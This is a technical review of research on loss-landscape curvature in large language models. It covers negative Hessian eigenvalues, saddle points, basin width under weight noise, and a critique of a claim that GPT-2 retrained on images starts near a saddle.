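The largest eigenvalue has the opposite bias, so a batch also exaggerates upward curvature. But in language models, the problem seems to be much worse for downward curvature. Cai and colleagues ran the Lanczos method on ten batches at the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training. The directions of strongest upward curvature and their eigenvalues were similar in all ten batches, but the directions of strongest downward curvature were nearly perpendicular from one batch to another, and their eigenvalues varied widely.

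Averaging over batches can make negative curvature much weaker. Suppose each of ten batches has a curvature of −100 along its own direction and zero along the other nine. The average curvature along each direction is then only −10.

### Weak but persistent negative curvature in pre-training

Cai and colleagues trained GPT-style models of four sizes, from 43 million to 787 million parameters, and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. Most of the runs used the smallest model. To compare downward with upward curvature, they defined saddleness as

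$$\nu=\frac{\max(0,-\lambda_{\min})}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

The function $f$ has a saddleness of 3. In the language models, the estimated smallest eigenvalue was negative throughout, but saddleness stayed below 0.1 after warm-up, the early phase of training when the learning rate rises.

This combination is the edge of convexity mentioned earlier, where the quadratic approximation diverges at every learning rate while real training stays stable. (A convex loss never bends downward.) The two-basin example $g(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac34(y^2-1)^2$ shows the same mismatch, although its negative curvature is relatively stronger. The point (0, 0.5) is on a hillside within one basin, not at a saddle point, and the loss there has a slope of −1.125 and a curvature of −0.75 along $y$. On the quadratic approximation at that point, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves about 2,000 units away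 within 100 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes almost ten times as many steps to go as far. On $g$ itself, both runs settle at the minimum, half a unit away.

To avoid the bias of single batches, Cai and colleagues repeatedly applied

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha(H_B+cI)x$$

to a vector $x$, with a new batch at every step and a small step size $\alpha$. The constant $c$ raises every curvature by the same amount. If it is too small to cancel the most negative population curvature, $x$ tends to grow along that direction. By repeatedly halving the range of possible values, they found roughly the smallest $c$ that stops the growth, and took $-c$ as the smallest eigenvalue.

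However, the procedure returns the upper end of the final range, which is always above zero, so it would report a slightly negative eigenvalue even for a Hessian that has none. Simulations of the quadratic approximation are better evidence that the negative curvature is real. They diverged at every learning rate until Cai and colleagues added enough upward curvature to cancel their estimate of the negative curvature.

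The procedure can also miss weak negative curvature. With a saddleness of 0.05, the part of $x$ along the most negative direction grows by at most 5% per step, or about 11-fold over the 50 steps used for the larger models. The lowest threshold they allow for detecting growth is a doubling of the whole vector's length. Ignoring batch noise, reaching it requires a cosine similarity of at least about 0.15 between the starting vector and the most negative direction. The starting vector is the optimiser's momentum, which may not be that well aligned. A saddleness of 3.8, as in the 70-billion-parameter model discussed below, would be very hard to miss because growth could reach 79% per step.

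Downward curvature can matter even when saddleness is below 0.1. Cai and colleagues found that training often runs at the edge of stability, where the learning rate is about as large as the upward curvature allows. For plain gradient descent on the full data, that limit is $2/\lambda_{\max}$. At this limit, with a saddleness of 0.05, a displacement along the direction of most negative curvature grows by 10% per step, so it goes from 0.001 to 0.1 in about 48 steps. The numbers differ for Adam with noisy batches, but a model probably keeps moving through places where the loss curves downward in some direction, rather than staying near one such saddle point for thousands of steps.

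### How curvature changes during pre-training

As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that the largest curvatures fall sharply early in training. Kalra and colleagues studied a much larger model, OLMo-2 7B, with a measure that needs less compute, which they call critical sharpness. They find the smallest learning rate, $\eta_c$, at which a step in the direction of the optimiser's next update would increase the loss. The critical sharpness is $2/\eta_c$. Finding it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

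The critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of its pre-training on 4 trillion tokens. It kept rising during mid-training, a further stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The learning rate fell during most of this time, which allows sharper curvature without instability. In smaller GPT-style models, Kalra and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rescaled to account for Adam's step sizes. This eigenvalue fell as the learning rate rose, stayed level while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell.

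Critical sharpness is positive even where the loss curves downward, so it cannot be used to detect negative curvature. At (0, 0.5) in the example $g$, the curvature in the downhill direction is −0.75. A step in that direction increases the loss only if it goes beyond $y=1.32$, on the far side of the minimum. This gives $\eta_c=0.73$ and a critical sharpness of 2.7.

Rising sharpness also makes saddleness harder to interpret. If the smallest eigenvalue stays at −5 while the largest rises from 50 to 500, the saddleness falls from 0.1 to 0.01. A low saddleness late in training therefore doesn't show that the downward curvature has weakened.

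### Strong negative curvature in finished models

Granziol measured a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own reasoning model (distillation). On a quarter of Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the Ritz values ranged from −82,222 to 21,408, so the most negative value was about 3.8 times as large in magnitude as the most positive. On 1% of a collection of news articles, they ranged from −72,160 to 23,686, a ratio of about 3.0.

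This curvature involved very few directions. Multiplying the Wikitext weights by 70 billion gives roughly 22 strongly downward directions and 28 strongly upward ones. Almost all of the weight belongs to a single Ritz value of 0.0145. These counts are rough because they come from one probe. The two lowest Ritz values, −82,222 and −81,375, are so close together that one may be a ghost.

The curvature alone doesn't show that moving along the most negative direction would greatly reduce the loss, as Granziol suggests it would, because a loss can bend sharply over a tiny distance. If the loss starts at 2, a curvature of −82,222 can last for at most 0.007 units before the loss reaches zero. By comparison, 70 billion weights of size 0.02 form a vector about 5,300 units long. If the curvature lasted for only 0.0001 units, it would lower the loss by about 0.0004.

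Granziol also studied Pythia-12B, whose training data, the Pile, are public. The model had negative eigenvalues on a small sample of the Pile, but they disappeared with a larger sample, as one would expect if they came from the bias described above. On Wikipedia, a larger sample shrank all the eigenvalues but left large negative ones. The Pile includes English Wikipedia, although Granziol describes Wikipedia as data the model was not trained on. The comparison is therefore probably between the whole training mixture and one part of it, where the loss can have a different shape.

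Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectral density of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They used Wikitext in sequences of only 64 tokens and again found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They call the plot "only indicative", because they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on and did not have the resources to repeat the measurement with samples of different sizes. They ran ten Lanczos iterations without correcting for loss of orthogonality between the vectors, but saw no obvious signs of rounding errors. They suggest that the negative eigenvalues show that the model has not memorised the text, and that this may help explain why models make up facts, but the measurement doesn't test either idea.

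Rounding may still have affected the result. They used a step of 0.0001, which changes each of 120 billion weights by about $3\times10^{-10}$ if the vector is spread evenly over them. In 32-bit numbers, a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about $2\times10^{-9}$, so it would stay the same. The same happens in Pythia-160M with a step of 0.00001, the size at which their own tests lost the structure of the spectrum. Vectors concentrated on fewer weights change each of them more, so the negative eigenvalues may still be real, but the measurement needs repeating with a larger step.

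### Why do the results disagree?

| Study | Model | Text | Saddleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 43 million to 787 million parameters, during pre-training | Held-out text from the training source | Below 0.1 after warm-up |
| Granziol | Pythia-12B | The Pile, larger sample | No negative eigenvalues found |
| Granziol | Pythia-12B | Wikipedia | Large negative eigenvalues |
| Granziol | Distilled Llama, 70 billion | Wikitext | 3.8 |
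| Granziol | Distilled Llama, 70 billion | News | 3.0 |
| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI model, 120 billion | Wikitext | Extremely large negative eigenvalues |

The saddleness values are not directly comparable, because Cai and colleagues' language-model results use a Hessian rescaled for Adam, while the other studies use the ordinary Hessian. The rescaling reduces the curvature along parameters that usually have large gradients, since Adam takes relatively small steps along them. Suppose the ordinary Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and −3, and Adam's rescaling divides them by 1 and 100. The new entries are 1 and −0.03, so the saddleness falls from 3 to 0.03. Such rescaling never changes the number of negative eigenvalues, but it can greatly change their relative size. (Cai and colleagues also add the weight-decay coefficient, 0.1, to every eigenvalue, which can remove only very weak negative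 curvature.)

They also removed sequences with very rare tokens, because Adam's rescaling can greatly inflate the curvature along those tokens' parameters. Inflated curvature can dominate the largest eigenvalues and make the saddleness look too small, so removing these sequences probably didn't cause the low values.

The data probably matter as well. The previous section showed, for a context with two possible continuations, that the loss can bend downward only if the model's probability for a token differs from that token's actual frequency. In a small sample, many contexts occur only once, so this frequency is 0 or 1 and the errors are large. These errors tend to cancel with more data of the kind the model was trained on, but not with a different kind of text that the model is systematically wrong about. This explanation fits both of the Pythia-12B results. Short sequences, like those used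 for the 120-billion-parameter model, may also increase the errors because they give the model little context.

However, sample size doesn't always matter. Granziol and Juarev found that the spectrum of Pythia-160M hardly changed when they used 30 times as much data from the Pile. Granziol also reports that the strong negative curvature of the 70-billion-parameter model persisted with larger samples, though the budget allowed only a limited test.

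Size alone is a poor explanation, since Pythia-12B is 15 times as large as Cai and colleagues' largest model but had no visible negative eigenvalues on the larger sample of the Pile. The curvature could still change between 12 billion and 70 billion parameters. Later training could also contribute, because the distilled model was last trained on reasoning outputs, not on encyclopedia or news articles. But it can't be the only cause, because Pythia-12B had large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia without any such training.

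Ten Lanczos rounds and a single probe are the least likely causes. Both make the counts unreliable and can hide extreme eigenvalues, but apart from rounding errors, neither can produce negative curvature that isn't there. The most plausible explanation is that the different Hessians and the unrepresentative text both contribute. Measuring both Hessians of one large model on increasingly large samples of its own pre-training data could test this.

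### The huge curvatures reported for Qwen3-8B

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, report far larger numbers. They were developing a way to fine-tune models without computing gradients. For Qwen3-8B on a task that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, they tested 8,000 random directions $z$ with the formula

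$$\hat c=\frac{\mathcal L(\theta+\varepsilon z)-2\mathcal L(\theta)+\mathcal L(\theta-\varepsilon z)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\varepsilon=10^{-4}.$$

They report curvatures of up to $10^8$, with both signs. (They also give the range as $-40^8$ to $30^8$, which is probably a misprint, because the lower end would require a loss above 30,000.)

Most of this size comes from the length of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is 1 or −1, so with 8 billion parameters its squared length is 8 billion. Dividing $10^8$ by this gives a curvature of only about 0.01 for a direction of length 1, the scale used for Granziol's −82,222. The two test points are each about 9 units from the model. Granziol and Juarev prove that this formula gives a weighted average of the curvature along the line between such points. A negative value therefore means the loss bends downward somewhere on the line, but not necessarily at the model.

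Rounding the loss could not produce numbers this large. For $\hat c$ to be $10^8$, the numerator must equal 1. For losses between 1 and 2 stored as 32-bit numbers, rounding can contribute at most about 24 to $\hat c$. In bfloat16, it can contribute up to about 1.6 million, which is still 60 times too small.

Rounding the weights could affect the curvature estimate. Chaubard and colleagues report using about 60 gigabytes of memory for a 30-billion-parameter model, which implies two bytes per weight. Their method adds $\varepsilon z$ to the weights, subtracts $2\varepsilon z$ and then adds $\varepsilon z$ back. In bfloat16, a two-byte format, a weight near 0.04 can change only in steps of about 0.00024. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and the weight's entry in $z$ is 1, adding 0.0001 has no effect, subtracting 0.0002 moves the weight down one step, and adding 0.0001 again has no effect, so the weight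 ends one step below its original value.

Over 1,000 random directions, such errors would typically add up to about 0.008, or a fifth of the weight, which could easily change the loss by 1. Whether the errors accumulated this way depends on the number format and on whether the program restored the original weights between directions. Until someone repeats the measurement in higher precision, these values are weak evidence of strong negative curvature.

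### What would make a landscape "saddle-dominated"?

One could call a landscape saddle-dominated if a large share of its directions bend downward. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) measures this with the negative spectral mass, the share of eigenvalues below −0.1% of the largest one. The 70-billion-parameter model's mass on Wikitext was tiny, about $3\times10^{-10}$. But only about 50 directions had strong curvature of either sign, and roughly 22 of them, almost half, bent downward. The other 70 billion or so eigenvalues are too close to zero for ten Lanczos rounds to determine their signs, so the total number of negative eigenvalues is unknown.

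Saddleness instead measures the strength of the downward curvature. Cai and colleagues' models were far from saddle-dominated by this measure, while the distilled 70-billion-parameter model was strongly saddle-dominated on Wikitext. This comparison still depends on the choice of Hessian.

Both measures leave out the gradient, so neither shows that a model is at a saddle point. Even studies that refer to saddle points may measure only curvature. The subtitle of *WinQ* (2026) describes the training of low-precision language models as "around saddle points", and the paper estimates eigenvalues from 200,000 training tokens. Granziol reports the spectra but not the gradient.

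It is hard to tell from strong curvature whether a critical point is nearby. In the quadratic approximation, the slope along an eigenvector reaches zero at a distance equal to the current slope divided by the size of the curvature. With a slope of 0.001, this distance is about 0.00000001 for a curvature of −82,222 and 1,000 for a curvature of 0.000001. A language model has billions of nearly flat directions, so even a very small slope along some of them could put the nearest critical point far away.

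## Does GPT-2 start near a high-energy saddle when it is retrained on images?

Luo and Shen (2026) make the most direct claim that a pre-trained language model lies near a high-energy saddle point. In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, they retrained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to classify images. They concluded that GPT-2 starts this training near such a saddle, that the saddle is easy to escape, and that this helps the model learn faster than a network with random weights. Their figures suggest strong curvature, some of it negative, but they don't show that the model is near a saddle point.

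### The experiment

Luo and Shen used the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They replaced its token input layer with a randomly initialized layer that takes small image patches as input. The transformer layers kept their weights from language pre-training. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design with all its weights randomly initialized.

Most of the results below are for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Some runs used the correct labels, and others used random labels for 15%, 30% or all of the images. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so its training accuracy on them measures how easily it fits data rather than how well it recognises objects.

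| Labels | Accuracy measured on | Pre-trained GPT-2 | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Test images | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Correct | Training images | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| 15% random | Training images | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| 30% random | Training images | 97.9% | 75.4% |
| All random | Training images | 93.9% | 34.2% |

Language pre-training made little difference to the final accuracy with correct labels, though the pre-trained model reached it sooner. With random labels the gap was 60 percentage points, but it was much smaller on some other data sets. On TinyImageNet, the pre-trained model fitted 95.3% of the random labels and the randomly initialised one fitted 94.2%. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, so memorising its labels takes more than four times as much information as CIFAR-10 does. Since a randomly initialised GPT-2 can memorise that much, its 34.2% on CIFAR-10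 probably reflects a training run that went badly.

The random labels may not have been entirely random. After training on them, the two models scored 6.3% and 2.5% on CIFAR-10's test images, where guessing would score 10%. Perhaps the replacement labels always differed from the correct ones, which would have given the models some information about the images.

### The curvature figures

Luo and Shen also compared the curvature of the image loss for the two models. They don't define their measures, so the last column gives their usual meanings.

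| Measure | Pre-trained GPT-2 | Random start | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative eigenvalue ratio | 0.65 | 0.35 | Share of the calculated Hessian eigenvalues that are negative |
| Hessian trace | 305,404 | 20,785 | Sum of all the eigenvalues |
| Spectral gap | 207,779 | 226 | Largest eigenvalue minus the second largest |
| Participation ratio | 0.336 | 0.778 | How evenly the curvature is spread over directions (1 is perfectly even) |
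| Kurtosis | 14.5 | −1.4 | How far a few extreme eigenvalues stand out from the rest |
| Gradient predictiveness | 0.044 | 0.830 | How well the gradient predicts what happens after a step |

In the pre-trained model, one upward direction seems to dominate. The spectral gap is about two thirds of the trace, compared with about 1% for the random start. The trace is positive, so the total upward curvature outweighs the total downward curvature, even though most of the calculated eigenvalues are negative. For example, two thirds of the eigenvalues 10, −1 and −1 are negative, but their trace is 8.

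The low gradient predictiveness is consistent with this. Moving 0.0001 along a direction with a curvature of 207,779 changes the slope by about 21, so the initial gradient is unreliable even over a short step. An unreliable gradient would normally make training harder, but Luo and Shen list low predictiveness among the signs that the landscape makes training easier.

The two negative eigenvalue ratios equal 13/20 and 7/20, so Luo and Shen may have calculated only 20 of each model's 355 million eigenvalues. If so, 65% is not the share of all directions in which the loss bends downward. The pre-trained model's kurtosis of 14.5 is consistent with this guess, since the kurtosis of 20 numbers can't exceed about 15.05. It reaches that maximum when 19 of the numbers are equal and one differs. With a kurtosis this close to the maximum, 19 of the eigenvalues would have to lie close together, which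 would limit the strongest negative curvature to about a fifth of the strongest positive one. The participation ratio fits less well. A common formula, $(\sum|\lambda_i|)^2/(n\sum\lambda_i^2)$, would give less than 0.2 for 20 such eigenvalues, so Luo and Shen may have used another one.

### Is the starting point near a saddle?

Luo and Shen report no gradient norm, so their eigenvalues alone can't show that the model is near a saddle point.

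The initial gradient probably depends on whether the labels are correct or random. GPT-2 has no outputs for image classes, so it needs a new output layer as well as a new input layer. If the output layer starts with tiny weights, the model gives each of the ten classes a probability of about one tenth. The gradient for one class's output weights is then a tenth of the difference between two averages of the model's internal features, one over all images and one over the images with that label. With correct labels, this gradient is not zero as long as the features distinguish cats from trucks. With random labels, the two averages are almost equal, so the gradient is close to zero. The gradients for the earlier layers are small in both cases, because they are multiplied by the tiny output weights.

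A model could therefore start close to a critical point of the random-label loss, but a network with entirely random weights could too. Luo and Shen don't say which labels they used for the curvature figures.

A high starting loss is not specific to language pre-training either. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, whatever its weights are. Both models have untrained input and output layers, so both probably start at about this loss or higher.

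Luo and Shen also infer that the saddle is easy to escape because a larger share of its eigenvalues are negative, but the speed of escape depends on how negative they are. Suppose 13 of the pre-trained model's eigenvalues are −1, while 7 of the randomly initialized model's are −100. The pre-trained model has more downhill directions, but at the same small learning rate, gradient descent would take about 100 times as long to leave its saddle.

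Strong upward curvature can slow the escape further, because it limits the learning rate. For plain gradient descent on the pre-trained model, the limit of $2/\lambda_{\max}$ would be about 0.00001. At that learning rate and a curvature of −1, moving from 0.001 to 0.1 away from the saddle would take about 480,000 steps. Luo and Shen's random-label runs on CIFAR-10 had about 313,000 steps in total. They used Adam, so this calculation does not predict what happened in their runs, but it shows why they would need to report the smallest eigenvalue, or an escape time, to support their claim.

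Their explanation for the slower model has a similar problem. They plotted the loss along the line from the start to the end of training and along one random direction. They took the rugged surface around the random start as a sign of many poor local minima. But 35% of that model's calculated eigenvalues were negative, and even one negative eigenvalue rules out a local minimum. By the reasoning they apply to the pre-trained model, the random start would also be near a saddle. In any case, starting near a saddle normally slows training.

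Even if the saddle claim were correct, it would apply only to the image loss. Luo and Shen measured a model whose token layer had been replaced with a randomly initialized image layer, so it isn't a point in GPT-2's language loss landscape. We can't tell from these figures whether the original GPT-2 is at a minimum of its language loss, at a saddle or on a slope.

### Why else might the pre-trained model fit faster?

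The learning rate may have suited the pre-trained model better. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) reported that GPT-2 could match fully trained networks on images and other non-language tasks with most of its language weights frozen. Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated four of these tasks with a wide range of learning rates in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021) and found that the result depended on the rate. They also trained all the weights of a smaller GPT-2, using the best learning rate for each starting point. It reached 77.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from pre-trained weights and 77.8% from random ones. On a harder version, in which the model reads each image pixel by pixel, pre-training still raised accuracy from 62.0% to 67.8%.

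The original learning rate of 0.001 was just below the point where the accuracy of fully trained networks collapsed. Luo and Shen used the same rate for a larger GPT-2. Their batch size and other settings were different, so the collapse may occur at a different rate, but the learning rate could explain why the model that started from random weights fitted so few of CIFAR-10's random labels. They tried lower rates in a separate test of whether random-label training produces useful image features, but did not tune the rate separately for pre-trained and random weights.

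*For Perception Tasks* also reports that randomly initialised language models perform about as well as pre-trained ones on perception tasks. But in that comparison the pre-trained models were at a disadvantage, because they were trained with LoRA, which updates only small matrices added to the original weights.

Another possibility is that pre-training leaves the weights at a better scale. *Transfusion* (2019) tested this in convolutional networks by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each pre-trained layer. These weights keep only the scale of the pre-trained ones, yet the networks still learned to read medical images faster than with ordinary random weights.

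For GPT-2, the same test gave mixed results. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* applied it with most of the weights frozen:

| Task | Pre-trained weights | Random, matched mean and variance | Ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling strings of bits | 100% | 100% | 75.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 56.5% | 61.7% |

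Scale could account for most of the benefit on the first two tasks, but on CIFAR-10 the matched weights did worse than ordinary random ones. Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, found that matched weights also did worse in networks that generate radiology images. One network had an error score of 32.34 after pre-training on natural images, 41.27 when it started from ordinary random weights and 62.64 when it started from matched ones.

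But matching the mean and variance of the weights does not reproduce their whole distribution. Luo and Shen found that GPT-2 has many more unusually large weights than networks trained on images. Shuffling the weights within each layer keeps every value and changes only their arrangement.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, used this method on an image transformer that they had first trained on strings of nested brackets. With its pretrained weights intact, the transformer reached 71.98% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, compared with 68.52% from a random start. With shuffled weights it reached 69.51%, so a little over a quarter of the benefit remained. The share can vary by task. According to *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), shuffling did much more harm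 to addition than to sorting or language modelling.

The arrangement of the weights could help because it contains computations useful for images as well as text. Luo and Shen's experiments with partial training offer some support. When they updated only the first five layers of the pre-trained model, it fitted 96.5% of CIFAR-10's random labels, slightly more than when they updated every layer. Updating only the last layer gave 43.1%. So the later layers worked well with their language weights unchanged once the early layers had adapted to images. But Luo and Shen did not repeat this with random weights in the later layers, so the results don't show how much the language weights contributed.

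The benefit may not be specific to language either. Chronos-T5, a model pre-trained on numerical time series, fitted 87.9% of the same random labels. Its architecture differs from GPT-2's, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from general-purpose computations or from a helpful weight scale or architecture.

### How to separate the explanations

The most useful test would be to train GPT-2 on the same images from three starts: its pre-trained weights, the same weights shuffled within each layer, and ordinary random weights. All three would need the same new input and output layers, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. If the gap between the pre-trained and random starts disappeared after tuning, the learning rate would explain it. If the shuffled model fitted as fast as the pre-trained one, the distribution of weight values would be enough to explain the benefit.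 If it fitted no faster than the random start, the benefit would depend on how the weights are arranged.

This would still not test the saddle claim, because shuffling also changes the curvature, and a useful arrangement of weights could produce a landscape that is easy to descend. A direct test would start by measuring the gradient over the full training set and searching for a critical point nearby. If researchers found one, they could identify the directions of strongest negative curvature and remove the part of each early update that lies along them. If the pre-trained model trains quickly because it escapes a saddle, blocking those directions should slow training much more than blocking the same number of random directions.

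## How can a model in a wide basin still have ways downhill?

The test at the end of the previous section uses random directions as a control because most directions matter little to a large model. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* supports this with experiments in which models with billions of parameters kept almost the same benchmark scores with a little random noise added to every weight. A model can keep its scores under this noise even if its loss still falls in some directions, so the result doesn't show that the models are at the bottom of a wide bowl. Benchmark scores can stay almost the same when the loss changes slightly, and a random move covers very little distance along any particular direction.

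### Adding noise to every weight

The main experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each weight, the researchers drew a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, multiplied it by a scale $\alpha$ and added the result to the weight. As they raised $\alpha$, they tested each model on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. They scored each answer 1 or 0.

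Qwen2.5-7B's programming score changed as follows:

| Noise scale $\alpha$ | Programming score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The mathematics and general-knowledge scores were flatter, staying at 0.84 and 0.76 up to a scale of 0.0015.

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's, measured by the noise added per weight. Random noise of size $\alpha$ per weight moves a model with $d$ parameters a total distance of about $\alpha\sqrt d$, so the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was about four times as wide in total distance.

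The researchers propose that later training forms narrower basins for safety, mathematics and coding near the basic basin that pre-training creates. In Llama and Qwen, the coding basin was narrower than the basic one, but the safety basin was just as wide. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower.

These widths are weak evidence about which stage of training created which basin. The researchers tested only models that had already learned to follow instructions, because the original pre-trained models can't hold a conversation. They also note that easier tests tend to have wider basins, which could produce the same nesting without separate stages.

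The absolute widths are uncertain too. In one test, the researchers concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01, but elsewhere they report that the score is constant only up to 0.001. The findings that the basin is flat and grows with model size are therefore more reliable than any particular width.

### The worst directions stay sharp

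The researchers also searched for the most harmful direction by using gradient steps to increase the loss while keeping the length of the move fixed. All the abilities had already collapsed at the smallest distance they tested in this direction, so the basin could be even narrower there than the plots show.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to an official version for very long texts behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of example instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers gave a direction along which the model quickly lost its safety but kept its other abilities.

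The researchers argue that harmless fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. Their measurements don't support this for moves of equal length. They pre-trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters to a loss of 3.05 on web text. Random noise with a scale of 0.005 raised the loss only to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, raised it to 3.51, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far.

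A wide basin can still help. When the researchers added noise to the weights throughout pre-training, the model tolerated random noise much better afterwards. Fine-tuning also harmed it less, and a move of the same length raised its loss on C4 only from 3.11 to 3.15.

They also prove a limit on the damage from a move in any direction. If $\sigma$ is the noise scale and $r$ the length of the move, the score averaged over noisy copies of the model can fall by at most

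$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

For $\sigma=0.003$, this limit reaches 1, the whole range of the score, at a distance of 0.0075. The noise moves a 7-billion-parameter model about 251 units, over 30,000 times as far, because it combines small moves of about 0.003 along each of 7 billion perpendicular directions.

### What a random move can miss

Take a random direction of length 1 in a space with $d$ dimensions. Its $d$ squared components add up to 1, and no component is special, so each averages $1/d$. For $k$ chosen directions at right angles to each other, the expected squared overlap is therefore

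$$\frac{k}{d}.$$

With 20 chosen directions in a model with 70 billion parameters, this is $20/(7\times10^{10})$, or about 3 parts in 10 billion. For a single chosen direction, the average cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, according to a formula that Li and colleagues quote in their work on landscape pictures. For this model, that is about 0.000003.

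Such a small overlap can hide even very strong negative curvature. Suppose 20 directions all have a curvature of −82,222, the most negative value that Granziol reported for a 70-billion-parameter model. Together they change the average curvature along a random direction by only

$$\frac{20\times(-82{,}222)}{7\times10^{10}}\approx-0.000023.$$

The remaining directions can cancel this if they bend upward by just 0.000023 on average. Böttcher and Wheeler prove that, in general, the expected curvature in a random slice is proportional to the average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is why the slices in the first section are misleading.

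The special directions may still have an effect despite the overlap calculation, because random moves are long. Noise with a scale of 0.001 moves a 70-billion-parameter model by about 265 units in total and by about 0.001 along each of the 20 directions. If their curvature lasted that far, they would lower the loss by about 0.8. A random test would miss this drop only if the other directions raised the loss by at least as much, or if the drop did not affect the scores. But the curvature may fade much sooner, in which case the drop would be small. The basin experiments did not include this model, so they don't show which is true.

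An ordinary slope is just as hard to find by trying random directions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the slope along a typical random direction is about 84,000 times smaller than the slope in the steepest downhill direction. A model in a wide basin can therefore have a way downhill even without negative curvature.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* gives a similar explanation. The researchers accept that pre-trained models have probably not reached a strict local minimum, and that negative eigenvalues would give them ways downhill. Random tests miss these directions because there are so few. They also treat the success of fine-tuning as practical proof that such directions exist, but this is less convincing because fine-tuning usually lowers a different loss.

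### Stepped scores on a smooth loss

Suppose the right answer to a question is a single token, and a model assigns it probability 0.6 and one wrong token the remaining 0.4. If the model always picks the most probable token, it answers correctly and scores 1. A move that raises the right token's probability to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.11, but the score is still 1. The score changes only if that probability drops below 0.5.

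A score can therefore be completely flat where the loss has a slope or negative curvature. This fits the smooth surface the researchers found with probability-based benchmarks.

Scores can also stay flat when the most probable tokens change. The researchers asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help with hacking a government database. All of the copies refused, but they worded their refusals differently, even though each always chose its most probable token. The noise changed the text but not the result that the benchmark measures.

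### Can random moves find improvements?

Small random changes to a pre-trained model's weights sometimes raise its score on a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise with a scale of 0.001 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task grew with model size. Copies that did better on one task tended to do worse on others. They conclude that a dense "thicket" of specialists surrounds the weights of large pre-trained models.

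They also turned this into a training method. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and had those 50 vote on the answer to each new question. With equal training compute, the method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning, although it needed 50 answers per question.

This can be consistent with the flat basins because the experiments had different aims. Each basin plot followed one random direction, while Gan and Isola compared many and picked the best. Small gains on particular tasks could easily go unnoticed in a plot that extends to the point where the model's performance collapses completely.

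The gains may not come from better weights nearby, either. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added random numbers to the logits, the scores that a model turns into token probabilities. Each version of the model used its own fixed set of random numbers for every token and question. They then selected the best versions and had them vote, as Gan and Isola did.

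They compared several methods on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3% |
| Sampled answers from the original model, with voting | 77.7% |
| Noise in the weights, 1,000 versions | 74.7% |
| Noise in the weights, 5,000 versions | 80.7% |
| Noise in the logits, 1,000 versions | 81.3% |

Voting over varied answers, which requires no change to the weights, explains much of the improvement here. For weaker models, selecting good versions matters more. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out a thicket of specialists, but the gains don't require one. Both studies measured task scores, so neither shows that random moves lower the pre-training loss.

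### When does a barrier prove that there is a ridge?

Another question about basins is whether two good models lie in the same one. Two trained networks are mode connected if a path of low loss joins them, and linearly mode connected if the straight line between them is such a path.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, extended this question to language models. They studied how training settings, tuning methods and data affect the connections between fine-tuned versions of a model, and how these connections change during pre-training. They also studied how the model's knowledge of a task changes along a path connecting two of these versions.

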